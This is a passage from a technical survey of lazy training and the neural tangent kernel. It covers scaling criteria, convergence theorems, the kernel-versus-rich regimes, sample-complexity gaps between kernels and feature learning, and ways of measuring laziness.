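To move the outputs from h(w₀) to y, the weights must travel a distance of roughly ‖h(w₀) − y‖/‖J‖. This changes J by about ‖D²h‖ times that distance, and κ is the size of this change as a fraction of ‖J‖.

A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary. Take the model f = a + 50b² with label 1, starting at a = b = 0. The second derivative with respect to b is 100 and the gradient has length 1, so κ = 100. But the gradient with respect to b is zero at the start and stays zero, so only a changes. Since f is linear in a, the model follows its linearised version exactly.

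The criterion is also only a rule of thumb, because it replaces matrices with their norms and uses the second derivative at a single point. The theorems below use bounds that hold throughout a region around w₀.

### How κ becomes small

The most direct way is to multiply the model's output by a scale factor α. Both J and D²h grow by a factor of α, so the ratio ‖D²h‖/‖J‖² shrinks by the same factor, and

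κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖J(w₀)‖²,

where h and its derivatives are those of the unscaled model. If the initial output is zero, κ is proportional to 1/α. If it isn't, the initial output grows along with α, and κ levels off at a positive value. Chizat and Bach therefore use a "doubling trick": they copy every neuron in the last hidden layer, keep its incoming weights and reverse the sign of its outgoing weight. The copies cancel the originals at the start, much like the paired neurons that Munteanu and colleagues later used to reduce the required width.

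Large initial weights can have the same effect as an explicit scale factor α, so a choice of initialisation can make training lazy unintentionally. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L, so starting with weights c times as large is equivalent to setting α = c^L. In a ten-layer network, making every initial weight 60% larger corresponds to a scale factor of about 110.

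The effect of width depends on how a network adds up its neurons' contributions. A two-layer network of width m can be written as α(m) Σ φ(θ_i, x), where φ(θ_i, x) is the contribution of neuron i, θ_i contains all of its weights, and the factor α(m) may depend on m. We assume that the neurons are initialised independently and that their average contribution is zero.

- The initial outputs have a size of order √m α(m), because contributions of random sign partly cancel. The labels are of order 1.
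- ‖J‖² adds up the contributions of m neurons, so it is of order m α(m)².
- ‖D²h‖ is only of order α(m), because each weight interacts with the weights of its own neuron and no others.

Putting these into the formula shows that κ is at most of order

(√m α(m) + 1) · α(m) / (m α(m)²) = 1/√m + 1/(m α(m)).

Under NTK scaling, α(m) = 1/√m and both terms equal 1/√m, so with 10,000 neurons the bound is 0.02, up to constants. Under mean-field scaling, α(m) = 1/m and the second term equals 1 at every width, so adding neurons does not make training lazy. The two networks have the same number of parameters and differ only in the constant in front of the sum.

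### Two weights at different scales

The two-weight network from earlier shows the effect of scale with the number of parameters fixed. Let the output be αab and the label 1, and start at (a, b) = (1, 0), where the output is zero. The gradient and the second derivative both have norm α there, so κ = 1/α. The linearised model is αb, and it fits the label when b moves to 1/α and a stays at 1.

Gradient flow on the real model conserves a² − b², which equals 1 here. Training ends when ab = 1/α. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the sum a² + b² grows from 1 to √(1 + 4/α²). The tangent kernel, α²(a² + b²), grows by the same factor.

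| α | κ | Final (a, b) | Final (a, b), linearised model | Distance moved | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1.272, 0.786) | (1, 1) | 0.83 | 124% |
| 10 | 0.1 | (1.005, 0.0995) | (1, 0.1) | 0.10 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.01 | (1.000, 0.0100) | (1, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.02% |

All three runs fit the same label and reach zero loss. The model ends far from its linearised version at α = 1 but is almost indistinguishable from it at α = 100. The number of parameters cannot explain this difference, because all three runs use the same two weights.

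Larger initial weights also make training lazier. The run from (3, 0) with α = 1 has κ = 1/9, and its kernel grows only from 9 to about 9.2, so it is fairly lazy.

The condition on the initial output matters too. If α = 100 and both weights start at 1, the output starts at 100 and has to fall to 1. The weights stay equal and shrink to 0.1 each, which reduces the kernel to 1% of its initial value. Here κ is about 0.5, and increasing α further does not lower it. The doubling trick changes the model to α(ab − cd), with all four weights starting at 1. Its initial output is zero, and its kernel changes by only about 0.001% during training.

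### What the theorems guarantee

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach prove four main theorems about gradient flow. They scale the model by α and divide its loss by α², so that the model's outputs change at a comparable speed for every α. They assume that the derivatives of the model and the loss do not change too abruptly.

Theorem 2.2 covers training up to a fixed time T for a model whose output is zero at initialisation. As α grows, the weights move a distance of order 1/α, and they stay within order 1/α² of the weights of the linearised model. The outputs of the two models differ by order 1/α. The theorem does not require a convex loss or more weights than examples, but the constants in its proof grow exponentially with T.

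For the squared loss, Theorem 2.3 replaces this exponential growth with a quadratic bound. After a training time equivalent to N gradient steps, each of size one over the square of the model's largest rate of change, the two models' outputs differ by at most N²κ times the initial error. Here κ now includes bounds on the derivatives over a whole ball. If κ is 0.0001, for example, the difference is at most 1% of the initial error after ten steps, but after a hundred the bound reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

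Theorem 2.4 covers training for unlimited time. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex as a function of the outputs, as the squared loss is, and that J has rank n at the start, which requires at least as many weights as examples. If the initial output is small enough and α is large enough, the model converges exponentially to the global minimum of the training loss. If the initial output is zero, then throughout training the weights also stay within order 1/α of their starting values, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the linearised model's.

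The proof follows the ball argument for wide networks, with α in place of the width. The size of the ball does not depend on α, while the distance that the weights travel is at most of order 1/α. For the squared loss and zero initial output, the condition on α is

α > 32 ‖J‖ · Lip(J) · ‖y‖ / σ³,

where σ is the smallest singular value of J at the start and Lip(J) bounds how fast J changes as the weights move. In the two-weight example this requires α > 32, although training there converges for every positive α. With many examples σ can be far smaller than ‖J‖, and the condition is then much stricter than a small κ. The reason is that κ depends on the largest singular value of J, whereas the components of the error that belong to small singular values decay slowly, which leaves more time for J to drift.

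Chizat, Oyallon and Bach also show that the difference between the real and linearised models' predictions on inputs outside the training set goes to zero as α grows, at a rate of about (log α)/α. A lazy network therefore has nearly the same expected loss as the corresponding kernel method.

Theorem 2.5 drops the assumption that there are enough weights to fit the data. It requires a strongly convex loss, a zero initial output, and a J whose rank is constant near w₀. The rank condition holds for almost every starting point. For large enough α, gradient flow then converges exponentially to a local minimum near w₀, so laziness does not depend on over-parameterisation. But this minimum may not be global, because small changes to the weights can produce only some of the possible outputs.

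Lazy training can fail even for a model with one weight and two training examples. Let the model's outputs be α sin w and (α/2) sin 2w, with labels −1 and 1, and start at w = 0, where both outputs are zero. Small changes in w move the two outputs in the same direction, but the labels require them to move in opposite directions. The gradient is zero, and w = 0 is a local minimum with a loss of 1. Near w = π, the outputs do move in opposite directions. With α = 10, the loss at w = π + 0.1 is about 0.00002, but a lazy model stays too close to w = 0 to reach that point.

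The same applies to training directly on the expected loss, where even a large network has too few weights to match every possible target. In their note, Chizat and Bach point out that this does not contradict their theorem on global convergence for two-layer networks. That theorem concerns infinitely many neurons, while Theorem 2.5 fixes the number of weights and then increases α. A lazy network's expected loss can also approach the minimum as the network grows, if its kernel is rich enough in the limit, but they warn that this may be unreasonably slow.

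### Scale or curvature?

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) object in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that scale does not explain why the networks Jacot and colleagues studied stay close to their initialisation. They split κ into two factors, the distance ‖h(w₀) − y‖ and the ratio ‖D²h‖/‖J‖². If a model's initial output is zero, multiplying the model by α has the same effect on κ as dividing the labels by α, which shrinks the distance. Networks under NTK scaling start with outputs of order 1 and their labels are not rescaled, so the distance stays of order 1 and κ is small because the ratio is small.

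The total Euclidean distance that a network's weights move during training does not shrink as the width m grows, contrary to the common statement that the weights of a wide network barely move. Each hidden-layer weight changes by only about 1/√m, but the number of weights grows with m. The total distance must be at least the required change in output divided by the largest gradient norm, and both of these stay of order 1. A wide network is still nearly linear throughout a ball of any fixed radius around its initialisation, provided that m is large enough for that radius.

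The explanation is that the first and second derivatives add up differently over neurons. In a two-layer network with a smooth σ, one input coordinate and fixed output weights, the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, so its norm is its largest entry, which is of order 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of m terms of order 1/m, so it stays of order 1. Liu and colleagues extend this to deep networks, where the second derivative depends on the largest influence that any single neuron has on the output, while the gradient depends on the combined influence of all neurons in a layer. Their result depends on the width of the narrowest hidden layer and requires a linear output layer.

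Liu and colleagues construct two exceptions that this account predicts. In the first, they apply a nonlinear function φ to the output z of a wide network. This multiplies the tangent kernel for an input by φ′(z)², and z must change by an amount that doesn't depend on width to fit the label. For example, if φ(z) = 2z + cos z, z starts at 0 and the label is π, then training must move z to π/2, where the slope φ′ is 1 instead of 2. The kernel for that input therefore falls to a quarter of its initial value at any width. In the second exception, a single narrow layer between very wide ones is enough to keep the second derivative from vanishing.

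In one set of experiments, two-layer networks with up to a million neurons were trained on 60 data points in three clusters. The kernel changed less as the width increased if the output was linear, but it always changed substantially if a nonlinear function was applied to the output. In a network with one narrow hidden layer and 10,000 neurons in each of the others, the change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width.

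Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges exponentially for a wide network with a nonlinear output function φ whose slope stays away from zero. The kernel then changes by a fixed factor, but its smallest eigenvalue stays positive, which is enough to prove convergence from the residual equation. Lazy training is therefore one way to guarantee convergence, but a model can also converge without it.

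The two explanations are compatible, since the choice of scale determines whether a wide network becomes lazy and the small second derivative explains how. For a two-layer network, the ratio ‖D²h‖/‖J‖² is of order 1/(m α(m)). It shrinks with width under NTK scaling but stays of order 1 under mean-field scaling, so having many neurons makes a network nearly linear only if the output scale allows it. Liu and colleagues note that their conclusions also hold under other common conventions, with smaller initial weights and no factor 1/√m. But those conventions change the units in which the weights are measured and leave the initial function unchanged, so they do not affect κ.

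### Initial scale and the choice of solution

An over-parameterised model can fit the training data in many ways, and scale affects which one training finds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues worked out this effect exactly for a small model in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020). The model is linear regression in d dimensions, f(x) = Σ β_i x_i, with each coefficient written as β_i = u_i² − v_i², and gradient flow trains the u_i and v_i. All 2d weights start at the same value s, so the initial output is zero. Multiplying the weights by c multiplies the output by c², so starting at s is equivalent to starting at 1 with a scale factor of s² on the output.

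The gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially. At any time u_i = s e^{z_i} and v_i = s e^{−z_i}, where the vector z is a weighted sum of the training inputs. It follows that

β_i = 2s² sinh(2z_i).

If s is large, a small z is enough to fit the data, and sinh(2z_i) ≈ 2z_i. The vector β is then a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the only such vector that fits the data is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the lazy solution. If s is small, z must be large. Because sinh grows exponentially, small differences between the z_i become large differences between the coefficients β_i, most of which stay near zero. In the limit s → 0, training finds a solution with the smallest sum of absolute values Σ|β_i|.

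Suppose there is one training example, x = (2, 1), with label 2. Every β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits it.

| Initial weight s | Coefficients after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | (0.80, 0.40) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) |

The lazy solution (0.8, 0.4) has coefficients proportional to the input. The other extreme, (1, 0), uses only the first coordinate. All the runs reach zero training loss, but they make different predictions on new inputs.

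The difference can be very large in high dimension. If only r of the d true coefficients are nonzero, and these are equal in size, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values predicts well from about r log d examples, while the lazy solution needs a number proportional to d. Ignoring constants, for r = 5 and d = 10,000 the first needs roughly 50 examples and the lazy solution needs 10,000.

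Woodworth and colleagues prove that s need only be polynomially large to reach the lazy solution but may have to be exponentially small to reach the other extreme. If the coefficients are differences of cubes or higher powers, which corresponds to a deeper network, a polynomially small s is enough. The relative sizes of the initial weights change the norm that the lazy solution minimises but have no effect in the limit of small s.

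Small initial weights slow training, because all-zero weights are a saddle point and training takes longer to leave it the closer it starts. Woodworth and colleagues suggest choosing the largest initialisation scale that still generalises well. Their theorems describe the solution gradient flow reaches if the loss goes to zero, but do not prove that it does. Simon and colleagues list lazy and rich learning among the simplifying limits that a theory of deep learning can build on.

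Woodworth and colleagues also conclude that width still matters. With a fixed width, their models become lazy only if the initial weights grow without limit. The doubling trick keeps the final output at zero, but the values inside the network still explode, and nobody trains realistic networks that way. Increasing the width is a more natural way to make a model lazy. They consider a product UVᵀ of two matrices with k columns each, whose entries start as independent Gaussians with standard deviation s. Each entry of the product is a sum of k terms with random signs, so its size is about σ = s²√k. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ and VVᵀ are sums of k positive terms, so they are larger, at about s²k = σ√k.

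These larger entries determine how the product changes during training. In a special case, Woodworth and colleagues prove that the solution depends on the limit of σ√k as k grows. For symmetric products, they prove that training is lazy if σ√k goes to infinity. For example, with k = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, the model's initial outputs are small, but σ√k is 10. The result agrees with the bound on κ for two-layer networks, because initial weights of size s correspond to an output factor of s², so m α(m) becomes ks², which equals σ√k.

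### When laziness breaks down

Some losses, such as the logistic loss, have no minimum at finite outputs. For a label of +1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^{−f}), which keeps falling as the output f grows. Theorem 2.2 covers this loss up to any fixed time, but Theorems 2.4 and 2.5 do not, because the loss flattens out and so is not strongly convex. Driving it to zero requires unbounded outputs, so the weights must eventually move arbitrarily far from their starting point.

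In the two-weight network with output αab and a start at (1, 0), training with the logistic loss makes the kernel, α²√(1 + 4(ab)²), grow without limit. The kernel has doubled when the output reaches about 0.87α. The loss at that point is about 0.0002 for α = 10 and below 10⁻³⁷ for α = 100, and the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with α. Training therefore leaves the lazy regime in this example whatever the scale, but with a large α this happens long after training would be stopped in practice.

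Jacot and colleagues fix the number of layers and let the width grow, and their conclusions can fail if depth and width grow together. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied randomly initialised ReLU networks with L layers of width m. They measured the kernel's randomness by the ratio of the mean of K(x, x)² to the square of the mean of K(x, x), which is 1 if the kernel is deterministic. Up to constant factors, this ratio is e^{5L/m}. The exponential is about 1.05 for 10 layers of width 1,000, but about 148 if the depth equals the width.

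Hanin and Nica also computed how much the kernel changes on average in the first step of stochastic gradient descent on one example with the squared loss. Relative to the kernel's average value, the change is proportional to the step size times

(L²/(m d)) · e^{5L/m},

again up to constant factors. For a fixed depth this vanishes as the width grows, as the NTK theory predicts. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, it does not vanish, and the kernel can adapt to the data however large the network is.

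Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, show that the effect of depth depends on the variance of the initial weights, which they set to v divided by the number of neurons in the layer below. In a ReLU network, gradients tend to shrink with depth if v < 2 and grow if v > 2. Hanin and Nica's result is for the boundary, v = 2. For v > 2, Seleznova and Kutyniok derive an exact formula for the same measure of randomness in the limit of large depth and width. When the depth is a tenth of the width, the formula gives about 1.45, so the kernel's standard deviation is two-thirds of its mean. When depth and width are equal, it gives 56, and the standard deviation is more than seven times the mean.

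For v < 2, the ratio tends to 1 and the relative change in the first step tends to zero, even when depth and width grow together. Seleznova and Kutyniok conclude that the kernel of a very deep network can stay roughly constant only in this case. But in such a network, the gradients with respect to the weights shrink as depth grows. In their formula for the average kernel, the weights' contribution contains the factor (v/2)^{L−1}, which is about 0.00003 for v = 1.8 and 100 layers. The biases' contribution does not vanish and is about 10 in the same example.

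Multiplying the output by α multiplies every entry of the kernel by α², so the kernel's relative spread across random initialisations stays the same, as Seleznova and Kutyniok note. Theorem 2.4 still applies to a deep network with a smooth σ if J has full rank, so a large enough α makes its training lazy. But the kernel it keeps during training may be far from the NTK and differ from one random initialisation to the next.

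Hanin and Nica caution that gradient-based training of fully connected ReLU networks is numerically unstable unless the ratio of depth to width is fairly small. They conjecture that in an intermediate regime, where this ratio is small but not zero, a network would be stable enough to train and its kernel would still adapt to the data.

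## What can a lazy network not learn efficiently?

A lazy network can fit any training labels if its tangent kernel has full rank, but its expected loss will be low only if the kernel also suits the target, the function that produces the labels. Lazy training does not adapt the kernel to the target, so a lazy network can need far more examples than a network that learns features.

### Counting dimensions

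If the initial output is zero, lazy training ends at the kernel regression predictor, which has the form

f(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i),

where k is the kernel and the sum runs over the n training examples. The labels affect only the coefficients a_i, so the predictor lies in a space of at most n dimensions that does not depend on them. If the target lies partly outside this space, no choice of coefficients can remove the error.

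For a fully connected network with independent Gaussian starting weights, the NTK is rotation-symmetric, meaning that k(x, x′) stays the same when both inputs are rotated together. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) note in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that this holds at any depth. If the input distribution is also rotation-symmetric, learning a function of one direction with this kernel takes as many examples as learning the same function of any other direction.

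Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d with d = 100, so that each coordinate is nearly a standard Gaussian. Let the target be (u·x)³ − 3(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector with 100 coordinates. This cubic is uncorrelated with every linear and quadratic function, apart from a small correction. As u varies, these cubics span a space of 171,600 dimensions, about d³/6. By symmetry, the n-dimensional space of predictors available from n examples captures on average at most n/171,600 of the target's variance. With 10,000 examples, that is at most 6%, and capturing 90% requires at least 154,000 examples.

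A general cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients, so any method needs roughly that many examples to learn one. The kernel is inefficient only when the target has a simpler description. It needs about as many examples to learn a cubic with 100 unknown parameters as to learn a general one.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues prove the general version for inputs on a sphere. If n is smaller than d^{ℓ+1} by a factor of at least a small power of d, no method based on a rotation-symmetric kernel can do better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel regression does as well as that polynomial once n exceeds d^ℓ by a factor of a small power of d. The cubic above therefore takes about d³ examples, or a million for d = 100. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem concerns the limit of large d and ignores constants such as 1/6. *How rotational invariance of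 common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) shows that such kernels are also restricted to low-degree polynomials for many other input distributions.

### A single neuron as the target

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves a lower bound for learning a single neuron with any model that draws r functions without knowledge of the target and then trains only their coefficients. These models include linearised networks and kernel methods.

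The argument starts with a linear target w·x, where w has length one, and uses r random linear functions as features. The model can only produce weight vectors in a random r-dimensional subspace. If r ≤ d/2, where d is the input dimension, a large part of w almost certainly lies outside this subspace, and the squared error is at least ¼ of the target's variance.

To approximate a single ReLU neuron, max(w·x + b, 0), a lazy network can need exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, w has norm d³, and the bias b is at most about 6d⁴ in magnitude. To bring the expected squared error down to 1/50, the number of features times the largest coefficient must then be at least e^{cd}/(200d⁴) for some constant c > 0.

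The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons to form a wave that oscillates along one direction. If that direction is random, any fixed function has an exponentially small correlation with the wave. Features drawn without knowledge of the direction therefore cannot reproduce the wave without exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients. If they could reproduce every neuron in the sum, they could also reproduce the wave, so there is at least one neuron they cannot reproduce under the same limits.

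This theorem requires an extremely accurate fit. If the target is divided by d³ so that the neuron's weight vector has length one, the permitted squared error shrinks to 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100. A rough fit can be much easier to achieve. For a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length one and no bias, the best linear function captures 73% of the variance under Gaussian inputs, and the best quadratic captures 97%. A suitable kernel can learn the quadratic part from about d² examples.

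Gradient descent on a single neuron does much better than a kernel. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theorem for a smooth, bounded and strictly increasing σ, with a target that is one such neuron plus noise. If n is at least a constant times d log d, the training loss has only one local minimum, gradient descent converges to it, and the expected loss exceeds the noise level by at most order √(d log n / n). For d = 100, d log d is about 460. An NTK model cannot learn this target to arbitrary accuracy from any fixed power of d examples. (Yehudai and Shamir cite similar positive results for ReLU neurons, but these usually leave out the bias, which their own lower bound relies on.)

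A single neuron can thus learn a target that a very wide network under NTK scaling cannot. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* argues that an infinitely wide network under mean-field scaling can learn the same target from a number of examples proportional to d. It only sketches the proof, which requires showing that the limiting equation for the neurons drives the expected loss to zero.

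### Too few neurons, or no regularisation

Lazy networks with too few neurons can also perform poorly, even with unlimited data. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of training a two-layer network with activation σ(z) = z² on a quadratic target with Gaussian inputs.

Suppose the target depends on one direction, as (u·x)² − 1 does, and take d = 100 and 50 neurons. In the limit of large d with the same ratio of neurons to dimensions, their formulas give the following results:

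| What training changes | Share of the target's variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Output weights only | At least 99% |
| Hidden weights of the linearised network | About 25% |
| Hidden weights of the real network | 0% |

The linearised network can fit the target only along the directions of its random starting weights, which span half of the space. The real network turns its neurons towards the directions that matter most. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues prove that, with the output weights fixed, stochastic gradient descent with small steps and fresh examples reaches the lowest expected loss possible for a network of that size. The gap disappears once there are at least as many neurons as dimensions, because the linearised network then also reaches zero expected loss. Ghorbani and colleagues expect gaps to remain for polynomials of higher degree.

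A regularised network can also learn from fewer examples than its kernel. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) construct a d-dimensional distribution that a network with a small weight penalty learns from order d examples, while its NTK needs order d². The result for the network assumes that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. They prove that noisy gradient descent finds this minimum for infinitely wide two-layer networks.

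### What one large gradient step adds

A single gradient step can be enough to find the direction that matters. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the labels are y = g(u·x), and a two-layer network starts with zero output. The first step moves a hidden neuron with weights w along the average of y σ′(w·x) x over the training examples, multiplied by the step size and the neuron's output weight. With unlimited data, integration by parts turns this average into

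E[g′(u·x) σ′(w·x)] u + E[g(u·x) σ″(w·x)] w.

The second term only rescales the neuron. The first moves it along u, although neither w nor the network contained any information about u.

For a ReLU network and g(z) = z³, the first coefficient is 1.5 and the second is zero. With n examples, the average also contains a random error of length about 2.7√(d/n). For d = 100, the cosine of the angle between the average and u is about 0.87 with 1,000 examples and 0.98 with 10,000, compared with about 0.1 for a random starting neuron. After a step that is small compared with the starting weights, the neurons still point roughly in their random starting directions. After a large step, nearly every neuron points roughly along u or −u, and training the output weights is close to fitting a function of one variable, provided that the neurons have different biases.

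The number of examples needed depends on the lowest-degree part of g. For g(z) = z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z, this is the linear part, 3z. For a typical smooth σ, a part of degree k moves the neuron towards u by an amount proportional to (u·w)^{k−1}, where u·w is about 1/√d at the start. This movement exceeds the random error, which is of order √(d/n), once n is larger than about d^k.

| Lowest-degree part of g | Size of the movement along u | Examples for one step, d = 100 |
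|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 100 |
| Quadratic | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Cubic | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

These figures leave out constants. For the cubic z³ − 3z, a single gradient step has no advantage over the kernel. For z³, the kernel can efficiently learn the linear part, which accounts for 60% of the variance, but the rest, z³ − 3z, is as hard for it as before. One gradient step finds the direction that both parts depend on.

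Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyse such a step when the width, the input dimension and the number of examples all grow in proportion. With a small step size, the new features perform better than the random ones but no better than the best linear model. With a large enough step size, they outperform a wide range of rotation-symmetric kernels on some targets.

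Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, prove that a network can learn a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions of a d-dimensional input from about d²r + dr^p examples, compared with about d^p for a kernel method. For d = 100, p = 3 and r = 1, that is roughly 10,000 examples instead of a million. The theorem requires the target's matrix of average second derivatives to have rank r, which excludes z³ − 3z because its average second derivative is zero.

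With more steps, a network can find relevant coordinates one after another. Suppose the inputs are d bits with values ±1 and the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The term x₁ makes the neurons sensitive to the first coordinate. Once they are, x₁x₂ produces a gradient along x₂, and x₁x₂x₃ then produces one along x₃. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, it has no single-variable term to start this process.

Abbe and co-workers generalise this in *The merged-staircase property* (2022). Their condition is that the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate to those before it. For targets that depend on a few coordinates, they prove that this condition is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network under mean-field scaling to learn by stochastic gradient descent from a number of examples proportional to d. By contrast, a kernel that treats all coordinates alike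 cannot give more weight to one triple of coordinates than to another, and there are 161,700 triples when d = 100.

The positive results in these three papers are for networks trained one layer at a time, rather than jointly as is usual. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues update the hidden layer once with the output layer fixed, then train only the output layer, and Damian and colleagues do the same. Abbe and co-workers also train the two layers one after the other to prove that their condition is nearly sufficient. Training the output layer alone is a convex problem, so these proofs avoid the circular argument that arises when all layers change together.

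### Experiments with a teacher of three neurons

In experiments, joint training shows a similar advantage over lazy training. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to match a teacher with three hidden neurons, using inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere. They made training lazier by increasing either the standard deviation τ of the initial weights or the factor multiplying the output.

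The first experiment is a two-dimensional illustration with 15 examples, 20 student neurons and three teacher neurons. When τ is small, the student's neurons move far and align with the teacher's, but when τ is large, they barely move. The training loss falls almost to zero in both cases.

In d = 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons, the test loss rises with τ and levels off at the loss of the linearised model. Chizat and colleagues also plotted the lowest test loss at any time during training, to check that the lazy networks weren't just training for too long. The lazy networks probably do badly because 1,000 examples is more than d but well below d² = 10,000. With that many examples, a rotation-symmetric kernel can learn little beyond the linear part of the teacher, even though the teacher has only about 300 parameters.

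Another panel shows results for different widths m in 100 dimensions. At large widths, the student's test loss is high when its output is scaled by 1/√m but stays fairly close to zero when its output is scaled by 1/m.

In the last panel, the student again has 50 neurons in 100 dimensions, but it trains on fresh examples at every step, so data is no longer scarce. Small values of τ still work well. At intermediate values, the loss was still falling slowly when training stopped. Large values still end at a high expected loss. The student's neurons start in 25 cancelling pairs, so its linearised version has at most 2,500 independent features, however much data there is.

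These experiments use a target that a small network can represent exactly, which favours feature learning. They also average over only five or ten runs per setting. But they compare the same architecture on the same task, changing only the scale.

### A gap that grows with depth

All the gaps so far come from high-dimensional inputs. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, look for one on the unit circle, where the input dimension is fixed. Their target is a sawtooth built by repeatedly applying a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each application doubles the number of peaks, so L layers with two neurons per layer produce 2^{L−1} peaks.

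On the circle, the NTK's eigenvalue for a wave of frequency k is proportional to 1/k², and making the kernel's network deeper changes only the constant. The kernel therefore needs many examples to learn rapid oscillations, even if a small deep network can generate them. Ganguli and Constantinescu state that kernel regression needs at least order 4^L examples, while the best possible method needs at most about L⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring these factors and constants, the bounds are about 17 million and 21,000 examples for L = 12.

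4^L comes from a worst case over all functions with the same kernel norm, and the sawtooth itself needs fewer examples when the labels have no noise. The kernel's predictor then matches the sawtooth at every example, and both have a typical slope of at most order 2^L, so between examples a distance h apart they can differ by only about 2^L h. About 2^L examples are therefore enough, up to a factor of order L. The number needed still appears to be exponential in L, because with far fewer examples than peaks the kernel fits a smoother function through the same points. But 2¹² is only 4,096, so the gap may appear only at larger depths.

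The comparison is also purely statistical, because the best possible method may use unlimited computation and gradient descent cannot. In the experiments, once L reached about 5, every trained network ended up predicting the sawtooth's average value instead of recovering the sawtooth. The result therefore shows a weakness of the kernel, but it does not show that feature learning overcomes it.

Ganguli and Constantinescu compared the NTK with a trained two-layer ReLU network on learning the product of four unknown bits out of 30. With 10,000 examples, the NTK predicted no better than a constant, while the network reached a test error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. There are 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30, and the kernel does not favour the right one. But on smooth, low-frequency waves, the NTK matched or beat the network when data was plentiful.

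### What the gaps imply for natural data

The lower bounds apply to kernels that do not favour the relevant directions. A kernel that depended only on u·x would learn the cubic in 100 dimensions from a few examples. The NTK of a convolutional network is not symmetric under all rotations of the image, so the d^k count does not apply to it directly. The theorems also do not establish how large the remaining error is in practice. A low-degree polynomial may already capture most of a target, as the single ReLU neuron shows.

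The inputs matter as much as the target. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, let the target depend on d₀ of the d dimensions and give the inputs r² times as much variance in those dimensions as in the others. The kernel then behaves as though the input dimension were

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

For d = 100, d₀ = 10 and r² = 10, the effective dimension is 10, and learning a cubic takes on the order of 1,000 examples instead of a million. When the inputs vary mostly along the directions that determine the labels, the kernel gets much of the benefit of feature learning even though its features are fixed.

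Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues suggest that images have this property because their content and labels depend mostly on coarse, low-frequency patterns. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. Two-layer networks and their kernels had similar accuracy on the original pictures. As the researchers added noise to the fine detail, which made the inputs vary more equally in all directions, the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the networks.

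## Do networks used in practice train lazily?

On Fashion-MNIST, two-layer networks and their kernels reached similar accuracy, so researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether a network trained lazily and have to measure the training itself. Convolutional networks that start from random weights and classify images well are not lazy, at least early in training. Pretrained language models fine-tuned on one more task are often closer to lazy, but how close depends on the measure.

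### How to measure laziness

The most direct test of laziness is to train a model and its linearised version and compare their predictions. Three other measures are also common:

- the relative weight movement ‖w − w₀‖/‖w₀‖, where w₀ is the starting point;
- the kernel distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity of the tangent kernels at two moments, treating each matrix as a long list of numbers;
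- the stability of activations, which is how often a ReLU neuron is on or off for the same inputs after training as before.

These measures can disagree. A model that is linear in its weights is lazy however far those weights move. Conversely, a small relative movement overall can include a large change in a few important weights. If a neuron's incoming weights double, its activations double too, but it stays on for the same inputs, so activation stability is still 100%.

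The kernel distance does not measure changes in the kernel's overall size. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the kernel is (a² + b²)x_i x_j, so the kernel distance is always zero, even in the run where the kernel grew by 124%. This may not matter, because under gradient flow a change in size alone makes training faster or slower without changing the path the outputs follow.

The kernel distance can also miss changes that affect what a network learns. Suppose a kernel had only the three leading eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues found on images of digits (0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078), and training reduced the last two to zero. The cosine similarity would still be 0.9996, even though the network could no longer correct errors along two of the three directions.

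Theorists do not agree on how to define feature learning, and *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) notes that there is no consensus on how to measure it either. Simon and colleagues give a minimum requirement that everyone accepts, which is that the hidden activations on a given input must change during training.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

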